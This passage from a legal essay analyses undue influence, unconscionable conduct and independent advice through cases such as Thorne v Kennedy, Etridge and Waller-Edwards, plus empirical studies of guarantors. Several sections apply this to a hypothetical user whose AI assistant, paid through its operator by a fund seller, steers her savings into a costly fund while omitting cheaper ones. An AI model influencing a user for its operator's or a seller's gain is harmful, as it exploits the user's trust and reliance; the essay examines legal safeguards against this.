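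In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, an outside adviser acted in good faith but gave inadequate advice. The judgment, reproduced in Supreme Today's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928), describes the claimant, a Malay widow, as "wholly illiterate and of great age". In April 1922 she signed a deed giving land in Singapore to her nephew by marriage. *Fiduciary Relationships*, a lawyer's note on the case, says the nephew managed all her affairs.

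According to the case summary *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, a solicitor established that a woman giving land to her nephew understood the deed and was signing it freely. But he did not ask enough to discover that the land was almost all she had. He also did not tell her that a will would be a better way to benefit her nephew and would let her keep the property while she lived and change her mind. The Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from British colonies, held that the gift failed. Maher and Puttick (2020) write in *Reconsidering Independent Advice* that the court required the advice a competent and honest adviser would give if acting solely in her interests. A solicitor who reads only the deed cannot give that advice, because it depends on what else the client owns and what else she could do.

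The Court of Appeal case *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997) involved three parties, because a bank took the security, but Lord Justice Millett also explained what advice must achieve when there are only two. According to Oxford University Press' *Contract Law*, Miss Burch's employer asked her to mortgage her flat so that his company could raise its overdraft by £20,000, to £270,000. The bank's standard form made her liable without limit for all the company's present and future debts. She had no stake in the company beyond her job. Someone had told her that she ought to take independent advice, but she took none.

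Lord Justice Millett said that the transaction "shocks the conscience of the court". He explained that showing Miss Burch understood the transaction and intended to enter it would not have been enough. An adviser who knew all the material facts would have had to advise her on its "propriety", meaning whether someone in her position should enter it. She would also have had to act on the advice, because the influence that made her want to sign might otherwise have made her disregard the adviser.

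A court had already refused to treat the chance to see a lawyer as a substitute for advice. In *Cresswell v Potter*, a case about an unfair bargain, a telephonist had given up her half of the family home for almost nothing when her marriage ended. Her former husband's counsel argued that she knew how to find a solicitor, because she had consulted solicitors about some furniture at around the same time. Mr Justice Megarry replied that the issue was whether she had received proper advice, and she had not. He accepted that nobody can be compelled to take advice, but said that someone who wants to keep an advantageous deal must at least have done something to show the other party what the transaction really is and why she needs advice.

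These rulings do not require a client to obey her lawyer. Ohrenstein notes that the adviser need not recommend the transaction, and that a competent adult may make an unwise one. If the client rejects the advice, the transaction may still stand, but the person who benefits needs evidence other than the advice to prove that she acted freely.

### Thorne v Kennedy

In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a woman who had the kind of advice Lord Justice Millett wanted and signed anyway. Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy, as the courts called them, met on a website for potential brides in 2006. She was 36, came from Eastern Europe, lived in the Middle East and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least $18 million. He told her early on that she would "have to sign paper" because his money was for his children. In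 February 2007 she moved to Australia to live with him, and they set the wedding for 30 September.

Mr Kennedy told a solicitor to draw up a prenuptial agreement on 8 August. Around 19 September he told Ms Thorne that there would be no wedding unless she signed. The next day he took her to Ms Harrison, an independent solicitor and accredited family law specialist, and waited outside in the car. Ms Thorne learned what the agreement contained only then, ten days before the wedding. By this time he had flown her parents and sister to Australia, the guests had their invitations, and her dress was ready.

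Ms Harrison wrote out her advice on 21 September, and Mr Kennedy's solicitors asked for a signature the same day. Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would receive nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later without children, she would receive $50,000, which Ms Harrison called "piteously small". Ms Harrison also wrote that her client seemed to be signing only so that the wedding would go ahead. On 24 September she went through the advice in person and told Ms Thorne not to sign. Ms Thorne took her to mean that it was the worst agreement Ms Harrison had ever seen. But Ms Thorne could not imagine a separation, and worried only about what would happen if Mr Kennedy died. His side accepted some minor changes on that point, and she signed on 26 September.

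The couple had agreed to sign a second, nearly identical agreement after the wedding. At a meeting on 5 November, Ms Harrison again urged her client, Ms Thorne, not to sign. Mr Kennedy telephoned during the meeting to ask how much longer it would take, and Ms Thorne signed that day. The couple separated in August 2011, and she went to court the following April.

The trial judge set both agreements aside, an appeal court restored them, and the High Court set them aside again. All seven of its judges found unconscionable conduct, meaning that one party knowingly exploits a special disadvantage that seriously affects the other's ability to judge their own interests. Mr Kennedy knew of Ms Thorne's disadvantage and had largely created it by bringing her to Australia and presenting the terms at the last moment.

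Five of the judges also found undue influence. They refused to presume it between engaged couples, whose circumstances vary too much, and relied on the trial judge's findings about this couple. Ms Thorne depended on Mr Kennedy "for all things" and had no permanent right to stay in Australia. She hoped for a child, and her family and guests were expecting a wedding. Without him she would have had "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community", and she believed she had no choice. The judges added that her signing against strong advice, when she knew the terms were grossly unreasonable, could itself support an inference of undue influence.

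Justice Gordon disagreed about undue influence. Ms Thorne understood the agreement, wanted the marriage and knew that no other terms were available. Her belief that she had no choice was correct, so it did not suggest impaired judgment. On this view, someone can think clearly and independently in a situation that another person has made intolerable. Justice Gordon would still have set the agreements aside because Mr Kennedy exploited that situation.

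Australian law already required each party to such an agreement to receive independent legal advice about its effect on their rights and its advantages and disadvantages, and to state in the agreement that they had received it. Ms Harrison gave that advice twice, and nobody disputed its accuracy. *Thorne* therefore shows a risk in any rule requiring an advocate, because a competent adviser can meet every requirement and still leave the client as dependent as before.

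### Two questions about any advice

After *Thorne*, Maher and Puttick proposed that courts ask whether independent advice is meant to help a person understand or to free them from influence, and from whose viewpoint the court should judge whether it worked. A court that takes the claimant's viewpoint asks whether the advice in fact achieved its purpose, while one that takes the other party's viewpoint asks only whether that party had good reason to think it did.

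For undue influence between two parties, they say the advice must in fact free the claimant from the influence. They find this rule in *Inche Noriah*, *Burch* and *Thorne*, and think it is right because anything less would leave her exposed to the influence the law is meant to protect her from. The rule is hard on the other party, since Mr Kennedy might sincerely have believed that a specialist's advice settled the matter and still have had no defence to undue influence. The courts require less of lenders in three-party cases.

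Unconscionable conduct requires both a special disadvantage and someone who exploits it. Maher and Puttick would look at the claimant's actual state to decide whether she was still at a disadvantage, and at what the other party knew to decide whether he exploited her. On their view, he should have a defence if he reasonably believed that the advice had freed her. A clear explanation may be enough for a client whose disadvantage is poor English, but it will probably not free a client who depends on the other party.

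Advice is least helpful against duress, where a threat or other illegitimate pressure leaves a person with no reasonable alternative. A lawyer can explain the person's options but usually cannot add a reasonable one. Maher and Puttick therefore reject the appeal court's view in *Thorne* that legal advice showed there had been no duress. They make an exception for the rare case in which a lawyer points out a reasonable option the client had overlooked.

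An English judge made the same point about a commercial deal. In *Alec Lobb v Total Oil* (1985), an indebted garage owner agreed to lease his site to Total and rent it back. His solicitor proposed changes, which Total refused, and then advised him against the deal. The owner thought he had no alternative because no one else would lend him what he needed. Lord Justice Dillon said it would be "unreal" to treat independent advice as a cure if the deal was otherwise tainted.

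### Does the law reward people who ignore advice?

As Maher and Puttick explain, *Thorne* seems to create an odd incentive, because the more forcefully a solicitor advises against an agreement, the better the client's case for escaping it later. A calculating client could get a strong warning, sign anyway, enjoy the benefits, and go to court if the arrangement went badly. Some commentators also fear that the decision treats certain adults as unable to make a binding choice even after excellent advice.

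Maher and Puttick reply that, on undue influence, *Thorne* is consistent with older law. Courts had long held that advice against a transaction does not rebut the presumption if the client ignores it. But ignoring advice does not by itself prove influence. The garage owner in *Alec Lobb* also signed against his solicitor's advice, and lost because Total had done nothing oppressive. A client who signs as part of a plan to escape later is following her own scheme, which is close to the opposite of undue influence.

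This reply deals with the calculating client only if a court can recognise her. She and a truly dependent client may leave identical files, each containing a strong letter of advice followed by a signature. The reply also gives the stronger party little certainty, since he cannot know when the client signs whether the advice has freed her from his influence. He can lower the risk by offering fairer terms and enough time. The five judges in *Thorne* included whether the terms could be negotiated, time for reflection and independent advice among the matters to consider in prenuptial cases.

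### If Maria's operator sells the fund

A court would first have to accept that influence exerted through software can count as undue influence. Paterson and Bant (2026) note in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define. The older cases suggest that this difference need not protect the operator. The judges in *Allcard* did not require a wrongful act or selfish motive, only a relationship open to abuse and a large gift. Maria's operator would be the company behind the influence and would also gain from it.

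No court has included AI assistants among the relationships in which it presumes influence, so Maria would have to prove that her assistant had influence over her. She has good evidence, because the assistant handles her bills largely unchecked, much like a person who manages an elderly relative's money. Marks's point that companies market AI systems as advisers would also help her.

She would find it harder to show that the transaction needs explaining, because people put savings into funds for ordinary reasons. If the fund is sound and fairly priced, the presumption probably never arises and the operator does not need to rely on an adviser's involvement as a defence. If the £20,000 was nearly all she had, or the charges were several times the usual rate, her case would be much stronger.

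Lawyers disagree about how the presumption works, which could matter for Maria. Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing ‘Fiduciary’ Undue Influence Law in Australia*, examines *Wu v Wu* (2024), about a man who left financial decisions to his wife. At 85, without independent advice, he joined in giving their home to one of their daughters. The court held that the daughter had not rebutted the presumption, and gave him back a half share. According to Bigwood, the presumption was traditionally a preventive rule: the claimant had to show only a risk of abuse, and the other side then had to prove that the claimant's consent was free and informed. He reads *Thorne* as having replaced that rule with an ordinary inference from common experience, but the court in *Wu* thought the traditional rule had survived. Maria would do better under the preventive rule, because judges have hardly any experience of AI assistants,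 unlike domineering relatives, and might hesitate to infer what usually happens when an assistant recommends a fund.

If the presumption did arise, the operator would have to show that Maria acted freely, and several kinds of safeguard would probably not be enough. A longer, franker prompt would improve her understanding, but it would come from the party that profits, like the warning in *Hartigan*. A link to an outside adviser does little if she never follows it, as *Burch* suggests. Advice she took when she installed the assistant two years earlier has the same weakness as the advice Miss Allcard had from her brother. If she needed the assistant's permission to reach an adviser, that requirement would resemble the mother superior's rule.

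An advocate who saw only the prompt and the fund's terms would repeat the solicitor's mistake in *Inche Noriah*. The advocate would also need to know what else Maria owns, which cheaper funds the assistant left out, and that the operator profits. If a fully informed advocate told her not to invest and she approved the transfer anyway, the consultation would not protect the operator. A court might treat her approval as evidence of the assistant's influence over her.

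If Maria alleged unconscionable conduct, the operator's own records could also count against it. On Maher and Puttick's approach, the operator could defend itself by showing that it reasonably believed the advice had freed her. That would be hard if its logs recorded her approving each of hundreds of earlier prompts within seconds, and approving this one just as fast after speaking to the advocate.

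In one respect, an advocate could do more for Maria than Ms Harrison could do for Ms Thorne, who knew how bad the agreement was but saw no way to refuse it. Maria can refuse without losing anything, and she has good alternatives that she may not have noticed, so an advocate could help just by showing her a cheaper fund or suggesting that she leave the money where it is. If the operator threatened to withdraw the assistant unless she invested, an advocate could still tell her how bad the bargain was, but could not make the operator keep the assistant running.

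## Court decisions on when a lender must insist on advice

A wife who guarantees her husband's debts can undo the transaction against him if she proves that his undue influence made her sign. That does not save her home, because the bank is the one seeking to sell it, and it paid out money in reliance on her signature. Maher and Puttick point out that independent advice in these three-party cases protects the guarantor from the influence and the lender from losing its security.

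### Why the bank in O'Brien could not plead ignorance

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* in 1993. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) sets out the facts. Mr O'Brien wanted a larger overdraft for a company in which he, but not his wife, had an interest. He falsely told her that the second mortgage on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last only three weeks. She signed without reading the deed or taking legal advice. When the overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full.

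Under the traditional rule, the bank would have lost its rights only if it had known what the husband had done. Lord Browne-Wilkinson went further and held that a lender is "on inquiry" when any wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, because the deal on its face brings her no financial advantage and such deals carry a substantial risk that the husband has misled or pressured her. If the lender then does nothing, the law treats it as if it had known of the wrong. Barclays could therefore enforce the mortgage only up to the £60,000 that Mr O'Brien had described.

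A lender that is "on inquiry" has to take steps that make a wrong less likely. The phrase is misleading, because the lender does not have to investigate anything. Lord Browne-Wilkinson suggested that someone from the bank meet the wife privately, without her husband, to tell her how much she might owe, warn her of the risk and urge her to take independent legal advice.

In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, decided at the same time, the court let the lender enforce a mortgage even though the wife had proved undue influence by her husband. Mr Pitt had pressed her into remortgaging their home so that he could buy shares, but the lender understood that the couple wanted a second home. The loan was made to both of them, apparently for a joint purpose, so the lender had no reason to suspect undue influence.

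### The procedure in Etridge

Banks did not hold the private meetings because they worried that customers would later claim a manager had made them promises. Instead, they asked solicitors to certify that they had explained the documents. The House of Lords considered the results of this practice in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which combined eight appeals. In seven, a wife was resisting a lender that wanted possession of her home, and in the eighth, a wife was suing her solicitors. Mrs Wallace said she spent at most three or four minutes with a solicitor who was acting for the bank. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank noticed after about nine months that it had no confirmation of independent advice and asked her husband's solicitors for it. A partner at the firm commented, "I do not think that independent legal advice was given."

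Lord Nicholls, with the support of the other four judges, set out what lenders should do in future. His rule applies whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between them is not commercial. The Court of Appeal had required more, such as the lender knowing that the couple lived together or that the guarantor placed implicit trust in the debtor over money. Lord Nicholls rejected this because a bank cannot assess how much a particular wife trusts her husband, and should not try. His rule also covers a daughter who guarantees her father's overdraft, and a wife who guarantees the debts of the couple's company, even if she is one of its directors. It does not cover guarantors who charge a fee, or ordinary joint loans.

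Once the trigger applies, the lender must contact the guarantor directly and tell her that it will require written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to prevent her from later disputing that the documents bind her. She chooses the solicitor and may use her husband's, but the lender should ask whether she would prefer a different one, and it must not go ahead until she has replied.

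The lender must also send the solicitor the financial facts, because it usually knows far more about the husband's affairs than the solicitor. These facts normally include the purpose of the new loan, its amount and terms, what the husband already owes, his current overdraft and a copy of any written application. The information is confidential, so the husband has to agree to its release, and the transaction cannot proceed if he refuses. A lender that suspects he has misled his wife, or that she is not acting freely, must tell her solicitor why.

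The solicitor then meets her face to face, without her husband, and explains the transaction in ordinary language. He should start by telling her that the bank will rely on his involvement if she later claims that her husband overrode her will. He must explain how much she could owe, that she could lose her home and become bankrupt, and that the bank might increase the loan or change its terms without asking her. They should discuss what she owns and whether the couple have other assets that could repay the debt. He must tell her clearly that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants him to negotiate terms such as a lower limit on her liability.

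Finally, the solicitor confirms to the lender in writing that he has given this advice, but only if she authorises him to. The lender may assume that he advised her properly unless it knows, or ought to have realised from facts it knows, that he did not.

If a lender skips the procedure, the guarantor must still prove undue influence or some other wrong, such as a false statement by her husband, to escape the guarantee. Mrs Etridge lost because the trial judge had found neither, so the bank's conduct made no difference. Advice is therefore not strictly compulsory, but a lender that omits it risks being unable to enforce the guarantee if the guarantor did not sign freely.

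### What the solicitor need not do

In 1998, at an earlier stage of the same case, the Court of Appeal had required much more of solicitors. They had to satisfy themselves that the client was free from improper influence. If they could not, they had to advise her not to sign, and stop acting for her if she insisted on signing.

Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because the questions would outrage many wives, solicitors are not equipped to judge what goes on in a marriage, and the husband would bear the cost even though nothing was wrong in most cases. A solicitor therefore need not certify that the wife is free from influence or approve the transaction, and he cannot veto it because it is unwise. If he thinks it is against her interests, he tells her so and explains why, and she decides. He must decline to act only in the exceptional case where it is "glaringly obvious" that someone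 is grievously wronging her.

The wife's solicitor may also act for the husband, but only if he sees no conflict of interest. Lord Nicholls accepted that a wife might speak less openly to her husband's solicitor, but gave more weight to the cost of a second one and to the advantages of an adviser who knows the family. Evidence in one of the appeals suggests that lenders could have followed a stricter rule. By 1988, National Westminster Bank was instructing its staff to make sure that the solicitor witnessing the guarantee was not also acting for the borrower. Lord Hobhouse observed that the bank's policy went further in some respects than the court's procedure.

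Lord Hobhouse also disagreed with Lord Scott's view, as he read it, that the lender need only believe the wife understood the nature and effect of the transaction. Lord Hobhouse replied that she must also have agreed freely and with knowledge of the true facts. Lord Bingham saw no significant difference of principle between Lord Scott and Lord Nicholls, but said that Lord Nicholls's opinion would prevail if there was one.

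Lord Hobhouse had the better account of undue influence, but the procedure he endorsed is closer to Lord Scott's view. Lord Nicholls wrote that the most a bank can reasonably do is check that someone has made the practical implications clear to the wife. Meeting her alone and telling her that she has a choice may help her to decide freely, but nobody has to find out whether she did. A wife who understands everything but signs because she is afraid of her husband can still undo the transaction against him, but normally not against a bank that followed the procedure and did not know about her fear. The judges in *Thorne* and *Burch* required more than understanding, but they were describing what the influential party himself must show.

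### Waller-Edwards and the mixed loan

*Etridge* did not settle how to treat loans that are partly for both partners and partly for one. Ms Waller-Edwards had a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and £150,000 in savings when she began a relationship with Mr Bishop, a builder, in late 2011. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged that house for £384,000. The bank understood that most of the money would repay an existing mortgage and help them buy another home. It also required Mr Bishop to clear two debts of his own, £25,000 on his car and £14,500 on a credit card.

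In fact £142,000 went to his former wife as a divorce payment and about £233,000 to the existing mortgage. That left roughly £9,000, so the loan cannot have covered most of the £39,500 in personal debts. The relationship soon ended, the repayments fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank went to court for possession of the house.

The trial judge found that all of these transactions resulted from Mr Bishop's undue influence. Three courts still ruled for the bank, because the debts it knew about made up just over 10% of the loan. The Court of Appeal held that judges should look at a mixed loan as a whole and decide, as a matter of "fact and degree", whether it was really for one partner's purposes.

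In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. A lender is now on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a couple's loan will, on the face of the transaction, pay off the debts of one of them, and the £39,500 in this case was clearly more than trivial.

Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, gave several reasons for preferring a simple rule. The *Etridge* procedure has no lighter version for smaller risks, so it would make little sense to use a sliding scale to decide when it applies. Guaranteeing a partner's debt does not become safer when it is combined with a joint loan. The Court of Appeal had wondered how a bank could know who used the car or benefited from the credit card. Lady Simler answered that the bank did not need to know, because it could see from the application that one partner was taking on the other's liability for nothing in return. Staff who handle large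 numbers of applications can apply that test without weighing each transaction. The bank argued that wider use of the procedure would burden borrowers and slow down lending, but it produced no evidence of this.

Because the rule is simple, it is also a crude guide to harm. Ms Waller-Edwards lost far more through the secret divorce payment than through the car loan and the credit card, yet only those two debts put the bank on inquiry. Without them, she would probably have lost her case, although Mr Bishop's influence over her would have been the same. Conversely, a contented couple who share a car may now have to pay for advice before they refinance it. In *Etridge – If in doubt, do*, the barrister Pavlovich (2025) expects lenders to need the procedure more often, and to use it when they are unsure what counts as trivial.

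Lenders must still respond to obvious warning signs that the simple test misses. Rowan (2025), in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, written before the Supreme Court ruled, argues that this duty gives lenders a reason not to look for such signs. In a 2008 case, a woman's partner was raising money against her property. A mortgage broker acting for the lender met her and learned that she had a disability and a poor grasp of the deal. The court set the transaction aside because of what the broker had learned, so a lender that never met her might have kept its security. Rowan would require banks to speak to each borrower even when a loan appears to be joint, since an abuser can tell the bank that the money is for both of them.

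### Who carries the risk

Counsel for the wives in *Etridge* said that independent legal advice, as banks then used it, was a fiction and the system a charade. Lord Hobhouse largely agreed, and quoted a lecture in which Sir Peter Millett said that banks almost always know it is false to assume that the advice was adequate. The judges meant the new procedure to give wives real advice.

But the procedure did not make lenders responsible for bad advice. Counsel had argued that a solicitor who explains documents at the bank's request is the bank's agent, so the bank should be responsible for his failures. Lord Nicholls replied that the solicitor acts only for the wife. If he advises her badly, she can sue him for damages, but the bank can usually still take the house. She may also struggle to prove what he failed to say. In the eighth appeal, a wife who sued her solicitors lost because she could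 not give reliable evidence of the advice she had received.

In *Legal Advice for Vulnerable Sureties*, Wong (2000) described how the Court of Appeal's more demanding rules shifted responsibility from banks to solicitors, and predicted that solicitors would either tell clients not to sign or charge them more. The House of Lords later reduced what solicitors had to do but left them liable for doing it badly. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, warns in *Undue influence – solicitors' duties post-Etridge* that the decision has not reduced solicitors' risk at all, and that proper advice will probably take "several chargeable hours". Lady Simler thought the advice unlikely to add materially to the cost of borrowing. That is plausible for a mortgage of £384,000, but less so for a small loan.

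Lord Nicholls defended the arrangement as a compromise that would not fully satisfy either side. The home is the most valuable asset of most couples who own one, and they should be free to borrow against it. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of British businesses and nearly a third of employment, and bank loans were by far their most important source of outside capital. Banks would stop accepting jointly owned homes as security if they could not rely on a wife's signature. No procedure can control what a couple say to each other in private, so only a ban on such guarantees could prevent every abuse.

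This defence is strongest if abuse is rare, and Lord Nicholls presumed that it affected only "a small minority". Auchmuty, in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2) and other appeals*, an alternative judgment written from a feminist perspective, assumes instead that undue influence in mortgage transactions "happens a lot". The true rate is unknown. The Supreme Court cited a 2024 report suggesting that as many as one in six British women has experienced financial abuse by a partner. Such abuse includes much more than pressure to give guarantees, but the report casts some doubt on Lord Nicholls's presumption.

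### Australia's different route

In *Garcia v National Australia Bank* (1998), the High Court of Australia declined to follow *O'Brien* and kept a rule from *Yerkey v Jones* (1939) that specifically protects wives. Mrs Garcia had guaranteed the debts of her husband's gold-trading company after he assured her there was no danger.

Under the Australian rule, a lender that knows the guarantor is the borrower's wife cannot enforce the guarantee if she gained nothing from it and did not understand it in essential respects. The lender can protect itself by explaining the guarantee to her, or by reasonably believing that a competent and independent outsider has done so. She doesn't have to prove that her husband did anything wrong. If she understood the guarantee but her husband overbore her will, *Yerkey* requires independent advice or relief from his influence, not just an explanation.

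Australian law distinguishes between a wife who was confused and one who was dominated, while the English procedure treats both alike. But Australian law gives lenders no fixed list of steps, and a court has to decide afterwards what the wife understood.

### A trigger for Maria's fund

When an outside company sells Maria the fund, the seller is in the bank's position and the operator is in the husband's. Under *O'Brien*, she could undo the purchase against the seller by showing either that the operator was acting as the seller's agent, or that the seller knew of the operator's influence or should be treated in law as having known. A commission alone might not prove that the operator was the seller's agent.

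The existing trigger would not help Maria here, because she is not taking on anybody else's debt. She is buying an investment in her own name, which on its face benefits her, much as a second home would have benefited Mrs Pitt. Lord Nicholls expected the principle to extend to many kinds of relationship, but he was discussing guarantees. A court would have to extend it to purchases, or a legislature would have to write a new trigger.

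An equally simple trigger would be a fact that the seller can find in its own records, without judging Maria's state of mind. The size of the transfer is easy to see but has little to do with influence. A trigger based on size would apply to a user who had researched the fund for a month and used the assistant only to send the money. Maria's reliance on the assistant is more closely related to influence, but the seller cannot see the operator's logs. Someone would also have to decide how much reliance is too much, which brings back the argument over fact and degree.

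The best candidate for the trigger is the seller's payment to the operator, because the seller always knows about it and it points directly to the conflict of interest. The law could require separate advice whenever a seller pays an operator for a user's agreement and the user commits more than a fixed sum, say £5,000.

Companies would look for ways around such a rule. A seller could pay the operator a flat annual fee, or the assistant could propose five transfers of £4,000. The rule would therefore have to cover any payment from the seller to the operator and add together related transfers, which would make it more complicated.

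Most of the *Etridge* steps could be adapted. Maria's assistant sorts her email and might summarise or bury the seller's message, so the seller would have to contact her directly through a channel the assistant does not control. The operator would have to give the adviser the amount of the payment and a list of the cheaper funds the assistant passed over. If the operator refused, the sale would stop. If the adviser were an AI system, the company running it would need to accept liability for bad advice and carry insurance, as solicitors do. Otherwise Maria would bear the risk of bad advice, which *Etridge* places on a professional.

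The seller would also have less to fear than a bank. A bank usually has to go to court to take a home, and a wife can then raise undue influence as a defence. The fund seller would already have Maria's £20,000. She would have to sue, prove that the assistant had improper influence over her, and risk spending much of the money on lawyers, so a seller might reasonably gamble on skipping the procedure. A legislature could change that by letting her cancel the purchase and recover her money whenever the adviser's confirmation is missing, without proving influence.

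## What guarantors and their solicitors say happens in practice

Under *Etridge*, a lender can normally rely on a solicitor's written confirmation that he advised the guarantor, so courts rarely learn what he told her. In three studies, two in England and one in Australia, researchers asked guarantors and solicitors whether they had met to discuss the guarantee and what happened when they did.

Belinda Fehlberg published the first study, *Sexually Transmitted Debt*, in 1997. In the early 1990s Fehlberg interviewed 22 people, 20 of them women, who had guaranteed the debts of a spouse or partner. Fehlberg also spoke to five borrowers, nine lenders and thirteen lawyers.

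*Darling, please sign this form* (Lovric and Millbank, 2003) is a study of guarantees in New South Wales. It draws on surveys of 87 guarantors, 89 solicitors, 47 barristers and 46 judges, and a review of 52 court cases. Of the guarantors, 39% had guaranteed a partner's loan, 26% an adult child's, and most of the rest a relative's or friend's.

For *Commerce over Care* (2021), Rowan interviewed 28 solicitors in England and Wales in 2018, seventeen years after *Etridge*. Some had advised guarantors, some had defended them when lenders tried to take their homes, and some had acted for lenders or borrowers. Rowan knew of no solicitor whose only work was advising guarantors. It was a tiny part of almost all the interviewees' work, and most practised commercial law.

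These accounts describe five ways advice fails. Often the guarantor gets none. When a guarantor does see a solicitor, the solicitor may be looking after someone else's interests, may only explain the form, or may become involved too late to change anything. Some guarantors receive sound advice and sign anyway.

### Who is missing from the samples

Lovric and Millbank found their guarantors through radio, newspapers, community legal centres and financial counsellors. They wanted to hear from people whose guarantees had caused no trouble, but most of those who came forward described bad experiences. They believe that most guarantees end without incident, but could not check this because only seven of the 112 lenders they asked for information answered.

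People who refused to sign are also missing, which can make advice look worse than it is. Suppose lenders ask 1,000 people for guarantees. Half get good advice, which persuades 200 of them to refuse, and everyone else signs. If one loan in ten then fails, 50 guarantors without advice and 30 with advice end up in trouble. A researcher who finds all 80 will meet 30 people who took advice and signed anyway, but none of the 200 who refused. Advice will seem useless, and also rarer than it was, because only 38% of the sample had any, compared with half of everyone asked.

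None of the three studies compared people who signed with advice to similar people who signed without it, so they can show how advice goes wrong but not how often it works. Solicitors also see clients who refuse to sign, so their answers give some indication of how often advice works, although they have a reason to describe their own work favourably. Rowan's interviewees often admitted falling short of what *Etridge* requires, and those admissions are more believable because they are unflattering.

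The number of court cases doesn't resolve the question either. Fewer disputes reached the law reports after *Etridge*, and the legal writer Nelson Enonchong inferred that banks had largely followed the procedure. Rowan suggests other explanations: court reforms encouraged people to settle, cuts to legal aid weakened the defence of those who could not pay, and banks may have settled embarrassing cases to keep them out of the reports.

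### Advice that never took place

Only 14% of the guarantors whom Lovric and Millbank surveyed had received legal advice before signing, and 20% said that anyone, including the lender, had suggested it. The share with advice was higher in the court cases, at 29%, but those generally involved larger loans.

Lenders instructed staff in their manuals to have guarantors sign at the lender's office, after independent advice and without the borrower present. But 22% of the surveyed guarantors signed at home. One signed in hospital and another at a greengrocer's near the bank.

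Everyone involved may be reluctant to raise the subject of advice. The borrower needs the money, the lender wants to complete the loan, and the guarantor may feel that asking for a lawyer would be an insult. The Country Women's Association of New South Wales said that people avoid asking relatives about their finances for fear of seeming to distrust them. In the survey, 76% of guarantors said they had signed because they trusted the borrower. Trust can thus make advice necessary and also stop a person from seeking it, which is a serious problem for any scheme that waits for users to ask for an advocate.

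Guarantors from non-English-speaking backgrounds seem to have been especially likely to go without advice. They appeared in 42% of the court cases, but only 5% of the solicitors said that the last guarantor they had advised before signing came from such a background.

Even a short explanation would have helped some of these guarantors. When their loans went wrong, 27% of them discovered they had signed an "all moneys" mortgage, which also covers debts the borrower takes on later.

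Lenders could also avoid the rules for guarantors by listing a guarantor as a joint borrower, a trend that Lovric and Millbank noticed. They describe Mrs A, a single mother of eight with limited English, who believed that she was guaranteeing a $10,000 loan to her brother-in-law. When he stopped paying, the lender came to her home and threatened to evict her. A lawyer then told her that she was a co-borrower, that the loan was for $30,000, and that her home was the security. A safeguard that applied only to people the contract called guarantors would not have covered her.

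### Solicitors with someone else to please

Eleven of Fehlberg's 22 guarantors had seen a solicitor, and the borrower was in the room for seven of those meetings. Lovric and Millbank report that the borrower had usually arranged and paid for the appointment, often with a solicitor he already knew. Guarantors therefore assumed that the solicitor was there for the borrower or the bank. None had expected legal advice, and most still believed afterwards that the solicitor had only witnessed their signature.

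The solicitors told Fehlberg that seeing a couple together was bad practice, but they did little to stop it because couples arrived together and the borrower had made the booking.

Eleven of the guarantors surveyed in New South Wales had received advice, three of them from the borrower's solicitor and one from the lender's. One solicitor who was also acting for the borrower explained only the "positive" aspects of the loan. Another, also acting for the borrower, said that the lender would reduce the loan and the project would falter unless the guarantor signed quickly.

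Eleven people are too few to show how common this was. Borrowers attended at least four of these meetings, but 88% of the surveyed solicitors said they saw their most recent client alone. The two groups were describing different meetings, and some solicitors may have recalled the proper practice rather than what they had done.

A solicitor's certificate does not prove that the solicitor was independent. In the Australian case *Tong v Esanda Finance*, a solicitor certified that he had no professional interest in the transaction on behalf of the lenders or borrowers, but later testified that he had believed he was acting for the borrowers.

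*Etridge* was meant to give the guarantor more control by having her choose the solicitor. Rowan found that she typically does not choose. Some of the solicitors interviewed gave advice quickly and formally to protect their relationships with "introducers", the people who referred clients to them. Most of the solicitors wanted to impress the lender.

A solicitor may meet a guarantor only once, but an introducer can send him clients for years. He can therefore favour the introducer without taking a bribe or meaning any harm. Rowan's interviewees often did not realise they were describing anything unethical. An AI advocate could have the same incentive. If Maria's assistant chose her advocate, or the advocate's maker relied on operators for users, an advocate that often advised against deals might get less work.

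### An explanation and nothing more

Fehlberg thought "basic explanation" described what solicitors provided more accurately than "independent legal advice". The Australian solicitors mostly agreed that their job was to explain the documents and the legal risks. According to Lovric and Millbank, about a quarter said they were there to make sure the guarantor understood what she was doing. A few said they protected her interests, and two said they protected the lender. None described the job as making sure she was free from undue influence.

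In their most recent case, 76% of the solicitors had no information about the borrower's finances, yet 95% thought they knew enough to give useful advice. Those answers are consistent only if useful advice means explaining the form. A guarantor who receives that kind of advice can learn that she might lose her house, but not whether that is likely.

Nearly half of the solicitors told the client to get more information or advice before signing, so many recognised the gap. But under a professional rule in New South Wales, they had to say that they were not qualified to give financial advice. In *Micarone v Perpetual Trustees*, a court estimated that covering the financial and practical side would take "several hours, if not a day or two", which few clients would pay for. Courts were also fairly easy to satisfy, and found the advice adequate in 77% of the reviewed cases where the guarantor had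 received any.

Fear of lawsuits also limits what solicitors say. In the survey, 48% worried about their own liability. The state's Law Society had reported that certificates of advice accounted for 15% of insurance claims against solicitors in 1998–99. When Lovric and Millbank asked the insurer, it said it kept no separate figures for certificates, and that all the categories they could fall under made up 1.5% of claims in 1999. No court in their sample held a solicitor liable for the loss. The fear still affected the rules, and since 2000 the guarantor, rather than the solicitor, has signed the declaration that she received advice.

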